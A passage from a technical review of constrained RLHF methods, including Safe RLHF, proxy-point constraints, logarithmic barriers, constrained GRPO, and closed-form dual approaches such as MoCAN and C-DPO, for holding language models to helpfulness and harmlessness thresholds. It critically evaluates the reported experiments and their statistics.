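Each round used a newly trained cost model, so a threshold of −3 may not be equally strict in the second and third rounds. The reference model also changed. The second round used the model from the first, so the KL penalty did not keep the later models close to Alpaca-7B.

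### Results over three rounds

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, and a tenth of the attack prompts from each round.

The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins. The win rates in the table are calculated from the gains in Elo, assuming the usual scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

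| Beaver-v3 compared with Alpaca-7B | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, human judges | 363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, human judges | 237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of judgements almost consistent. Both show large improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness, but they differ by 119 points on helpfulness and on which quality improved more. GPT-4's harmlessness scores also partly reflect helpfulness, because its instructions said that a response which already met the safety criteria should try to add more helpful information. This brings back some of the mixing that the separate labels were meant to remove.

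By the unified models' scores, the first two rounds mainly lowered cost, and the third mainly raised reward while most responses stayed harmless. Safe RLHF attributes this to the multiplier, which gives harm less weight once the model is safe enough. The algorithm should behave this way, but the third round also used new data and new reward and cost models, and put less weight on matching the Alpaca examples. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes from the multiplier's.

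The evidence for the helpfulness gain is also limited. Most of the described evaluation prompts concern safety, and the paper reports no refusal rate on benign requests. On a dangerous prompt, a judge may reasonably find a long refusal with reasons and a referral more helpful than a curt one. Beaver-v3 gave such a refusal when asked about murder weapons, directing the user to a mental health professional and a crisis centre. Answers like this could raise the helpfulness score without improving the model at ordinary tasks, and over-refusal could rise unnoticed.

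### Adaptive multiplier and fixed weights

To test whether the adaptive multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues trained other models on a fixed combination, R − νC, with the weight ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They used GPT-4 as the judge to calculate each model's win rates against Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the improvements were smaller than with Safe RLHF.

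This result is hard to interpret because, if a constrained run settles, its final policy also maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. Some value of ν should therefore do about as well. The search tried only seven values, with none between 0.01 and 0.5 or between 2 and 5. A finer search could find a better balance, but it might not close the whole gap. If Safe RLHF beat a fixed-weight model on both reward and cost without moving further from the reference model, then the fixed-weight run had failed to maximise its own objective. Safe RLHF's advantage would then come from how training proceeded rather than from the final weights on reward and cost.

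Part of Safe RLHF's advantage could also come from its normalisation, which affects the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. In the paper, the fixed-weight reward is not divided by 1 + ν. Scaling it the same way as Safe RLHF leaves a KL coefficient of β/(1 + ν), which is half of Safe RLHF's at ν = 1 (in the conference version), a third at ν = 2 and about a hundredth at ν = 100. If the researchers ran the baseline in this form, the fixed-weight models were freer to drift from the reference model and exploit errors in the reward and cost models.

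Safe RLHF did better than seven untuned fixed weights in this setup, but GPT-4 was the only judge, which adds uncertainty because its helpfulness judgments differed so much from people's. The result is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier can save developers from searching for a weight, but weak evidence that it can produce models that no fixed weight can.

The researchers also ran conventional RLHF, using a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses. This raised helpfulness notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two methods differ in their labels, number of scoring models and training objective, so the comparison supports Safe RLHF as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

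### How far the study tests joint thresholds

Safe RLHF set no minimum for helpfulness, so the study shows improvement in both helpfulness and harmlessness but doesn't test whether a model can meet a threshold for each. The multiplier, λ, responds only to cost. If helpfulness had fallen below a level that users would accept, the algorithm would not have raised its weight, 1/(1 + λ), in response. A persistent safety violation would have pushed that weight towards zero.

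If a developer required at most 5% harmful responses and at least the helpfulness of Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v3 would meet both thresholds on this evaluation set. But Alpaca-7B is a weak baseline for helpfulness. Because Elo scores only compare models with one another, the published results can't show whether Beaver-v3 would meet an absolute standard, such as answering 90% of benign requests.

The paper gives only indirect evidence that its models met the cost threshold. It plots average cost during Beaver-v1's training but does not state whether each selected model met the threshold. The researchers chose each model by testing several checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) with the unified models and a small human evaluation, looking for one that had trained enough without exploiting its reward and cost models. A Beaver model therefore need not come from the point where the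 policy and the multiplier settled. The researchers selected models for the competing methods in the same way, which makes the comparisons fairer. The 2.45% harmful rate is strong evidence that Beaver-v3 became much safer, but the algorithm constrained average cost, which is a different measure.

### Later data and an extension to images

The same group expanded the data the following year in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024), which has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with answers from Llama-family models. It covers 19 harm categories instead of 14 and grades harm at three levels, from minor to severe. The original labels recorded only safe or unsafe, so developers could not directly train a model to allow some minor harm but almost no severe harm. Severity labels would allow a separate threshold for each level.

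The dataset also contains 166,800 preference records, though *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports 83,400 entries, exactly half as many, and attributes the labels to 28 people with help from GPT-4. Some records rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately and others give one overall preference, so researchers can compare the two kinds of label on a larger scale. Researchers still use the data with the original starting model, Alpaca-7B. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for example, trains that model on a version with 10,000 samples. Using the same model makes new methods easier to compare with Safe RLHF, but Alpaca-7B is far weaker than current models, and its initial harmful response rate of more than 50% left a lot of room to improve.

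In *Safe RLHF-V*, members of the group (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to models that take images as well as text. They again collected separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. Their seven-point safety scale runs from −3 to 3, with 0 or 1 for a bare refusal and 2 or 3 for an answer that also warns or advises the user. The scale thus rewards the model for doing more than refusing harmful requests, but it does not cover refusals of benign ones.

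Ji and colleagues report that Safe RLHF-V, which extends the method beyond its original text-only setting, improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Training again maximised helpfulness without setting a minimum for it. Because training was "highly unstable", the researchers added a limit, which they call a budget bound, to steady it. When performance stalled, they often could not tell whether the preference data were flawed, the training settings were poor, or constrained optimisation did not work for these models.

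## How can several reward models be held at target levels together?

Safe RLHF constrained a single score, but the Lagrangian method works with any number of them. Researchers have used several constraints at once to keep reward model scores within the range where they are informative, and to limit both harmful answers and refusals.

### Proxy points

As training pushes a reward model's score up, the text usually improves at first and then gets worse. Moskovitz and colleagues call the score where the decline starts the proxy point. They looked for proxy points in a small dialogue task. GPT-2 read a snippet from DailyDialog, a set of human conversation transcripts, and wrote the next line.

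Two reward models scored each line. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the one in the transcript, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured quality by averaging six text statistics instead of using human ratings. Three statistics measure overlap with the transcript and three measure diversity. They were chosen so that over-optimising either reward model would eventually lower the average, not to model human preferences. The experiments can therefore show that constraints control over-optimisation, but not that people would prefer the resulting text.

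Moskovitz and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on the METEOR and intent rewards separately, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward value at which it peaked is called the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and found its highest point. This differed from the pair of proxy points found separately, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. If training on METEOR also changes the intent score, the best METEOR value depends on where the intent score ends up. They tested only one pair of reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how the shift depends on the strength of the correlation.

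The main experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. No run had reached the highest point of the fitted surface, so the researchers could not know beforehand whether any policy would hit both targets.

### Four ways to use the targets

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four formulations. In the table, vᵢ is the average score from reward model i, θᵢ is its target, and αᵢ is a fixed weight. The term v_KL is the negative KL divergence from the original GPT-2, so a higher v_KL means the model has changed less.

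| Method | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | None, only reach the targets | vᵢ = θᵢ |
| μ-PPO | Maximise v_KL | vᵢ ≥ θᵢ |
| All-PPO | Maximise Σ αᵢvᵢ | vᵢ ≤ θᵢ and v_KL ≥ θ_KL |
| ξ-PPO | Maximise v_KL | vᵢ = θᵢ |

In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, staying close to the original GPT-2 is the objective instead of a penalty. The reward for each token is −log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the original model. The policy should then change only as much as the targets require. Without the targets, the best policy would be the original model.

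μ-PPO treats the targets as minimums. Once a score passes its target, its multiplier can fall to zero but not below, so the score may keep rising if training on the other reward model carries it along. ξ-PPO drops the floor at zero, so a negative multiplier can penalise a score for being too high. That would be dangerous for harmlessness, but it is useful when overshooting the target makes the text worse.

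PPO-SAT has no multipliers. It uses the reward −Σ αᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)², so the developer still has to choose the weights αᵢ. The published pseudocode applies this penalty to individual scores, not to their average. For the intent score, the target is to match the intent 48% of the time, but a line that misses it has a penalty of 0.48², or 0.23, and a line that matches it has a penalty of 0.52², or 0.27. A policy that never matches the intent therefore has the smallest intent penalty.

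The same algorithm could enforce minimum levels of helpfulness and harmlessness, but thresholds at proxy points are meant to guard against over-optimisation, and developers choose them to maximise some other measure of quality. Unlike exceeding a minimum level, exceeding a proxy point makes the model worse, and a model slightly below a proxy point may still be usable.

### Results with two reward models

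To keep training stable, Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the multipliers. A function f maps each multiplier m to a weight between 0 and 1 in μ-PPO, and between −1 and 1 in ξ-PPO. The policy then trains on a mixture of advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average:

(2 − f(m₁) − f(m₂)) · A_KL + f(m₁) · A₁ + f(m₂) · A₂

The researchers picked the best fixed weights for ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, as many as they used to find the proxy points. Over 128,000 training steps and five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored higher in evaluation than the other methods, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse. The researchers attributed this to instability, because All-PPO maximises the same scores that its constraints hold down. In runs three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO.

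In the plotted results, μ-PPO approximately reached both targets and then exceeded the intent target, while ξ-PPO stayed close to both. These results show that a policy near both targets exists. Reaching these targets together was probably easier than reaching helpfulness and harmlessness targets would be, because both scores here rise with similarity to the same line of a transcript.

Moving ξ-PPO's targets up or down by 10% lowered the final evaluation score. With lower targets, the score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher targets, the KL objective had no effect on training, and both rewards rose beyond their useful range. This can happen because, in the formula above, f(m₁) and f(m₂) approach 1 if both scores stay below target, so the weight on the KL term approaches zero. Bounded multipliers can also make it harder to notice that a threshold is out of reach.

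*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization* studies correlation, which requires more than one reward model, but its method also works with one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version with a single constraint on a reward model built from a language model, again with KL divergence as the objective.

### Searching for the thresholds

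Finding the proxy points took ten runs before the final one, or about 1.4 million training steps in total. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to reduce this number by searching for the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two thresholds, it keeps a triangle of candidate pairs and repeatedly replaces the worst corner with a more promising pair. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each new pair, and the search uses the resulting evaluation score to choose the next one.

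The search obtained strong evaluation scores with far less computation. In one illustrated run, it stopped at a local maximum, but some other runs found the highest point of the fitted surface.

When the initial triangle covered the whole range of scores, the search proposed pairs of thresholds that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers therefore started the search near the original model's scores and limited each pair to an eighth of the run. If the policy had not reached the pair by then, they evaluated the policy as it was. This limit saves time, but it treats an unreachable pair the same as one that only needs longer training.

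They also found that the region of attainable pairs was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good pair. The search may work less well with more reward models or a larger region, neither of which they tested.

### Logarithmic barriers

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaced learned multipliers with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as a policy approaches a threshold. It also merged fine-tuning on example answers with reward training. The combined stage minimises the prediction loss on the examples while keeping the average of each reward above a minimum, and it does not need a KL penalty.

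Let the margin be a reward's average minus its threshold. With k constraints and a barrier strength of τ, the weight on each reward is:

τ / (k · max(margin, τ²))

The weight is small when the margin is wide. When the margin is τ² or less, including when the policy misses the threshold, the weight stays at its maximum of 1/(kτ). Training starts with a large τ and gradually shrinks it, which raises this maximum. Unlike a learned multiplier, which depends on past violations, this weight depends only on the current margin and the schedule for τ.

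In the toy example with the means 2 apart, suppose the developer again maximises helpfulness with a harmlessness threshold of 90%. At τ = 0.1, the best policy has 93.5% harmlessness and 68.5% helpfulness. At τ = 0.01 it has 90.5% and 75.4%, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the constrained optimum of 90% and 76.4%. Harmlessness therefore approaches the threshold from above with the barrier, whereas it approached from below with the learned multiplier in the earlier table. This comparison assumes that training finds the best policy for each τ. Dhillon and colleagues take only one gradient step at a time, and say that convergence isn't guaranteed for language models.

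They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on UltraChat, a large set of instructional conversations. In one experiment, ten models each had two constraints, a minimum and a maximum average length. These are the results for the four narrowest ranges:

| Required average length, in tokens | Average reached |
|---|---|
| 75 to 87.5 | 82.9 |
| 87.5 to 100 | 92.7 |
| 100 to 112.5 | 104.8 |
| 112.5 to 125 | 117.3 |

The other six models also met their constraints. Controlling the length barely affected their prediction losses, which were between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 for a model without constraints.

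Another experiment set minimum thresholds for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using two reward models trained on human preferences. The seven pairs of thresholds ranged from 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness to the reverse, with 3 and 3 in the middle. Dhillon and colleagues report that the barrier models met all seven pairs. With both thresholds at 3, the barrier model's prediction loss was 0.814, compared with 0.822 for a model trained with learned multipliers. The learned multipliers also satisfied the constraints but overshot them, and their results depended heavily on the learning rate, so better tuning might have narrowed this small difference.

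This experiment directly tested two thresholds together, but the same reward models provided the training signal and the final scores, so a policy that exploited errors in both models could pass. The experiment also did not reach the limit, because no pair of targets set both scores to 4.

### How the multipliers interact

Thresholds on conflicting behaviours are harder to enforce together because each multiplier affects every score. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* derives this effect for a policy that is optimal for the current multipliers under a KL penalty of strength β. A small increase in the multiplier on reward k changes the average of reward j at the rate Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)/β, where the covariance is taken across possible responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts.

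Suppose the more helpful responses to a prompt tend to be less harmless, with a covariance of −0.02, and β is 0.1. Raising the helpfulness multiplier by 0.5 lowers average harmlessness by about 0.1. The harmlessness multiplier then has to rise, which lowers helpfulness.

With one constraint, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so raising the multiplier never lowers the score it applies to. A developer can then find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. With several constraints, a developer can't use this search, and the paper's convergence rates for a single multiplier don't apply.

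The paper's experiment on real preference data has only one constraint. It maximises safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness, which reverses the roles in Safe RLHF. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities of two recorded responses to each prompt instead of fine-tuning a language model. The helpfulness threshold was −0.6473. On the training data, average helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479, 0.0006 short of the threshold, and safety improved from −1.90 to −1.60. On the test data, average helpfulness was −0.6287, which meets the threshold. All these scores come from the fitted reward models, so they are evidence about the optimiser more than about how a language model would behave.

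### Several constraints in group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common alternative to PPO that doesn't train a separate network to predict rewards. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can cancel a Lagrange multiplier, as Han (2026) explains in *Safety as a Budget*. Suppose the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Two responses have p equal to 0.2 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 if λ is 0, and 0 and −2 if λ is 4. In both cases, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into 1 and −1. Raising the multiplier therefore doesn't strengthen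 the pressure against harm. In Han's runs with this normalisation, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% without constraints.

When several scores vary within a group, the multiplier still has an effect, but a distorted one. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that the effective weight on score k is λₖσₖ/σ, where σₖ is that score's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the whole mixture. Changing any multiplier changes σ, and so changes every weight. They instead standardise each score separately and then combine the results using the multipliers. They acknowledge that the resulting update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*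 (2026) also describes a version of GRPO that computes separate advantages before combining them.

They tested the method on a driving task, using a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Three constraints each required a 99% success rate, and the objective combined progress and comfort. The table gives the results on real scenes from a difficult test set.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction |
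|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, scores mixed first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, scores standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| Rule-based planner with privileged information | 94.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Standardising first helped, but no method met all three thresholds, which may be infeasible for these scenes. The multipliers respond only to training scenes, so a policy could meet the thresholds in training and still miss them on a harder test.

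Girgis and colleagues also trained language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems with shorter reasoning, placing constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The model with 3 billion parameters reached 80.2%, 98.7% and 99.4% on these measures, compared with 77.0%, 91.1% and 97.7% for an unconstrained method for multiple rewards. The thresholds were meant to stop the model from sacrificing correct answers for shorter reasoning, and again were not acceptance standards.

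Han's experiment is closer to a joint test of harmlessness and over-refusal. Han fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model for images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful answers to harmful requests and 10% on refusals of benign requests. A second, frozen language model scored the responses by estimating the probability of each behaviour.

This scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. To get the measured rate down to 10%, the true rate would have had to be −6%, so the measured constraint was impossible to satisfy. Its multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, although an independent judge found that the model refused only about 2% of benign requests. Han corrected the probabilities used for the constraints, using responses that the judge had labelled. The results are averages over three seeds:

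| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no constraints | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Scores standardised separately, uncorrected constraints | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Scores standardised separately, corrected constraints | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| No division by standard deviation, no constraints | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| No division by standard deviation, uncorrected constraints | 11.9% | 1.3% |
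| No division by standard deviation, corrected constraints | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The best run met both ceilings, but so did standard GRPO without constraints. The runs without division are better evidence that the constraints work, because there the unconstrained model exceeded the harm ceiling and the corrected constraints brought harm below it. The over-refusal figures come from only 100 benign requests, so each refusal changes the rate by one percentage point.

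The harm multiplier may not have settled, either. In one corrected run, the judge labelled 3.2% of responses to harmful prompts as harmful over the last 20 of 80 training steps, well below the 10% limit. The multiplier should shrink to zero if the policy stays that far below the limit, but it still averaged about 2 at the end of training in the corrected runs. Longer training might therefore have let the harm rate rise back towards the limit.

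Han also varied the harm ceiling. With ceilings of 20%, 10% and 5%, harm rates on held-out prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Each stricter ceiling reduced harm, but the model trained with the 5% ceiling exceeded that limit.

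## Can the right weights be found without the full reinforcement-learning loop?

Primal-dual methods learn their multipliers while the policy trains, so a developer finds the right values only at the end of an expensive and sometimes unstable run. When the objective includes a KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for any choice of multipliers. A developer can use this formula to estimate the right multipliers from the reference model's own responses, and then train the policy once.

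Most of these methods replace reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses labelled better and worse. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward for a response and adjusts the policy until this implicit reward predicts the labels.

### The dual in closed form

Suppose a developer maximises a helpfulness reward r, with a KL penalty of strength β, and sets a threshold on a safety score g. Huang and colleagues express the threshold as an improvement b over the reference model's average. Let h = g − E_ref[g] − b, so that the policy meets the threshold if its average h is at least zero. The Lagrangian is then:

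E[r + λh] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now define a policy that reweights the reference model's responses:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r + λh)/β) / Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential over the reference model's responses to prompt x, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r + λh and substituting the result turns the Lagrangian into:

β · E[ln Z_λ(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

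Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the best policy, and the dual function is:

D(λ) = β · E[ln Z_λ(x)]

With several thresholds, λh becomes Σ λᵢhᵢ. The formula uses only the reference model and the scores. D is convex because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in λ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The slope of D is the average of h under π_λ, which is how far that policy exceeds the threshold. The policy therefore meets the threshold exactly at the minimum, unless the minimum is at λ = 0 and the threshold has no effect.

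Suppose the reference model answers a risky request in full, in part or with a refusal, each a third of the time. The helpfulness scores are 2, 1 and 0, the safety scores are −3, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The reference model averages 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.

| Required safety improvement b | Multiplier λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
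| 0 | 0.35 | 30.9% | 45.5% | 23.6% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 9.5% | 52.5% | 38.0% | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 3.20 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.10 |
| 1.99 | 5.60 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.01 |

### One-shot dualisation

Huang and colleagues' main algorithm, MoCAN, finds the multiplier λ from samples before training. It draws many responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them for helpfulness (r) and safety (g). For a trial value of λ, it weights each response in proportion to exp((r + λg)/β) and takes the weighted average of the safety scores. This estimates how safe the best policy for that λ would be, without training it. The algorithm then adjusts λ until the estimate meets the threshold. A developer can reuse the same scores to find the multiplier for another threshold or another β.

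To train the final model, MoCAN scores both responses in each pair with r + λg and randomly labels one as better, with the higher-scoring response more likely to be chosen. It then runs DPO once on these labels.

The experiments started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF. The researchers scored responses with the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models, reversing the sign of the cost so that a higher score means a safer response. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and set β to 0.1. The table compares the predicted improvement in safety with the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's improvement.

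| Multiplier λ | Predicted improvement | Achieved improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

These are good predictions. Two models did better than predicted and none clearly did worse, though the strictest request is at the top of its interval. At λ = 0.75, helpfulness and safety scores were visibly better than the starting model's, while larger multipliers tended to give safer but less helpful models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method compared at any given level of helpfulness, including against Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1. Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU.

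A second algorithm, PeCAN, works without reward or safety models. It trains one model with DPO on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, then uses their implicit rewards as scores. Preferences alone cannot set a score's zero point, as Safe RLHF's cost model showed, so PeCAN can require a safety improvement over the reference model but not an absolute level of safety. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the implicit rewards being less well calibrated than the scoring models. They did not test whether PeCAN's models met their thresholds.

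The same formula also works at inference time, where Lagrangian reward augmentation leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Searching for the weight, or choosing it

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) finds the multiplier by training a model for each value it tries. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) relabel response pairs using r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the multiplier, and run DPO on the new labels. They then measure the trained model's average cost, update λ and repeat. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

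They trained Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on average cost:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |

With λ = 0.4, the model narrowly met the limit and gained 2.48 points of reward over the starting model. The test used five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. If the published spread of 16.70 is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average cost is between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how similar the responses to each prompt are. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is also weak evidence for the method, because Beaver-v1 started from an older model and its cost was far below the limit, which probably lowered its reward.

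Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, propose SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, with the helpful model as the new reference and a KL coefficient of β/λ. This works because exp((r + λg)/β) equals exp(r/β) times exp(λg/β). In the example above, the first stage gives the top row of the table, and a second stage with λ = 0.68 gives the row for b = 1. The order doesn't matter in theory, but the result is exact only if each stage reaches its optimum.

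SACPO's two stages can use different prompts and different kinds of labels, such as single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. But the second stage needs a value for β/λ, so someone has to choose the multiplier λ. Huang and colleagues object that SACPO sets λ conservatively and so may not solve the original problem.

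The methods therefore save work in different places:

| Method | Needed beforehand | Training |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | Reward and safety models, scored reference responses | One DPO run |
| PeCAN | Preferences for each behaviour | One DPO run per behaviour, then a final run |
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models | One DPO run per multiplier tried |
| SACPO | Data for each behaviour, a multiplier | One run per behaviour |

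### Correcting the multiplier after training

MoCAN doesn't check whether the trained model reaches the predicted level. Zhang and colleagues add this check in an iterative method that starts from the one-shot multiplier, trains for one pass over the data, samples responses from the new model and adjusts the multiplier according to the measured violation. They ran four rounds with the same starting model and published scorers as Huang and colleagues, using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. The one-shot models trained for four passes at a fixed multiplier. The table gives improvements over the starting model.

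| Requested safety | One-shot safety | Iterative safety | One-shot helpfulness | Iterative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The iterative models met six of the seven requests, and the one-shot models met two. The average distance from the request was 0.74 points for the iterative models and 1.52 for the one-shot models. The identical figures for requests of 3 and 4 suggest that the same iterative model was used for both.

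Most of these requests were lenient in absolute terms. The starting model's safety score averaged about −7 on the test prompts, so a model that improves by only 3 to 6 points still averages below zero, on the unsafe side. Only requests for an improvement of 7 points or more were as strict as Safe RLHF's first round.

The results also don't show that a better multiplier caused the gain. In the run for a request of 9, the multiplier stayed between about 0.81 and 0.84 while the safety improvement rose from 5.38 after the first round to 11.30 after the second. The one-shot model reached 9.57 with its multiplier fixed at 0.823. The extra pass over the data is a more likely cause of the gain than the change in the multiplier. The iterative method also redraws the training labels each round and selects a model using validation prompts, and either step could have helped.

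The iterative method took about 5.5 hours per model on eight GPUs, nearly three hours more than one-shot training. That is a modest amount of extra time for measuring the achieved level, which a developer would want to do before release anyway.

### Why the achieved level can miss the request

One source of error is sampling too few responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than about 100 gave multipliers that were too large, especially for strict thresholds, while about 600 prompts were enough. The small β helps explain this. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher on r + λg gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. The estimate for each prompt therefore depends mainly on its few highest-scoring responses, and a small sample may miss better ones. If the best sampled responses are less safe than those the policy could learn to give, the calculated λ is larger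 to make up for the difference.

A multiplier that is too large makes a model safer than requested, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues' one-shot models overshot at 8 and 9. Their shortfalls at 3 to 7 must have another cause, such as DPO not reaching the best policy for the given multiplier.

The multiplier may not carry over between set-ups either. Huang and colleagues' model with λ = 0.90 improved safety by about 4 points, while Zhang and colleagues' one-shot model with λ = 0.823 improved it by 9.57. Both started from the same model and used β = 0.1 and scorers with the same names. But the safety scores in the two papers span different ranges, so the researchers may have applied the scorers differently.

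A network with limited parameters may also be unable to represent π_λ. From the network's imitation error ν, which also appears in their bound on the duality gap, Zhang and colleagues prove that the one-shot model's average safety differs from the true optimum's by at most:

√(2L(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν)

Here L is the largest curvature of the dual function and M is the largest absolute score. Suppose M is 20, λ is 1, β is 0.1 and the safety scores for one prompt have a variance of at most 1, so L is 10. Guaranteeing an error below one point then requires ν to be about 0.001, on a scale where two completely different distributions are 2 apart. A real network is unlikely to come that close on every prompt, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks but not how large it is in practice. The corresponding bound for the iterative method is looser if the multipliers are similar, so the theory doesn't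 explain why that method did better.

A model that meets the thresholds can still be less safe than its score suggests, because the scorers make errors. On Zhang and colleagues' training data, the cost model agreed with the human safety ranking for 77.80% of pairs, and the reward model agreed with the helpfulness ranking for 83.12%. These errors cannot explain the missed thresholds in the tables, because the same scorers set the thresholds and measured the results.

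Huang and colleagues prove that the true shortfall is at most a multiple of the scorer's typical error on the reference model's responses. The multiple grows as the policy moves away from that model. Their formula gives 1.4 for a policy identical to the reference model and 7.8 for one that gives only the responses in a particular 1% of the reference distribution. Strict thresholds tend to require larger moves, so a scorer accurate enough for a lenient threshold may not be accurate enough for a strict one.

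GPT-4o mini, an independent judge, preferred the iterative models on both helpfulness and safety at most threshold levels. This supports the ranking of the two methods, but not the claim that any model reached its requested level.

### Strict feasibility and infeasible thresholds

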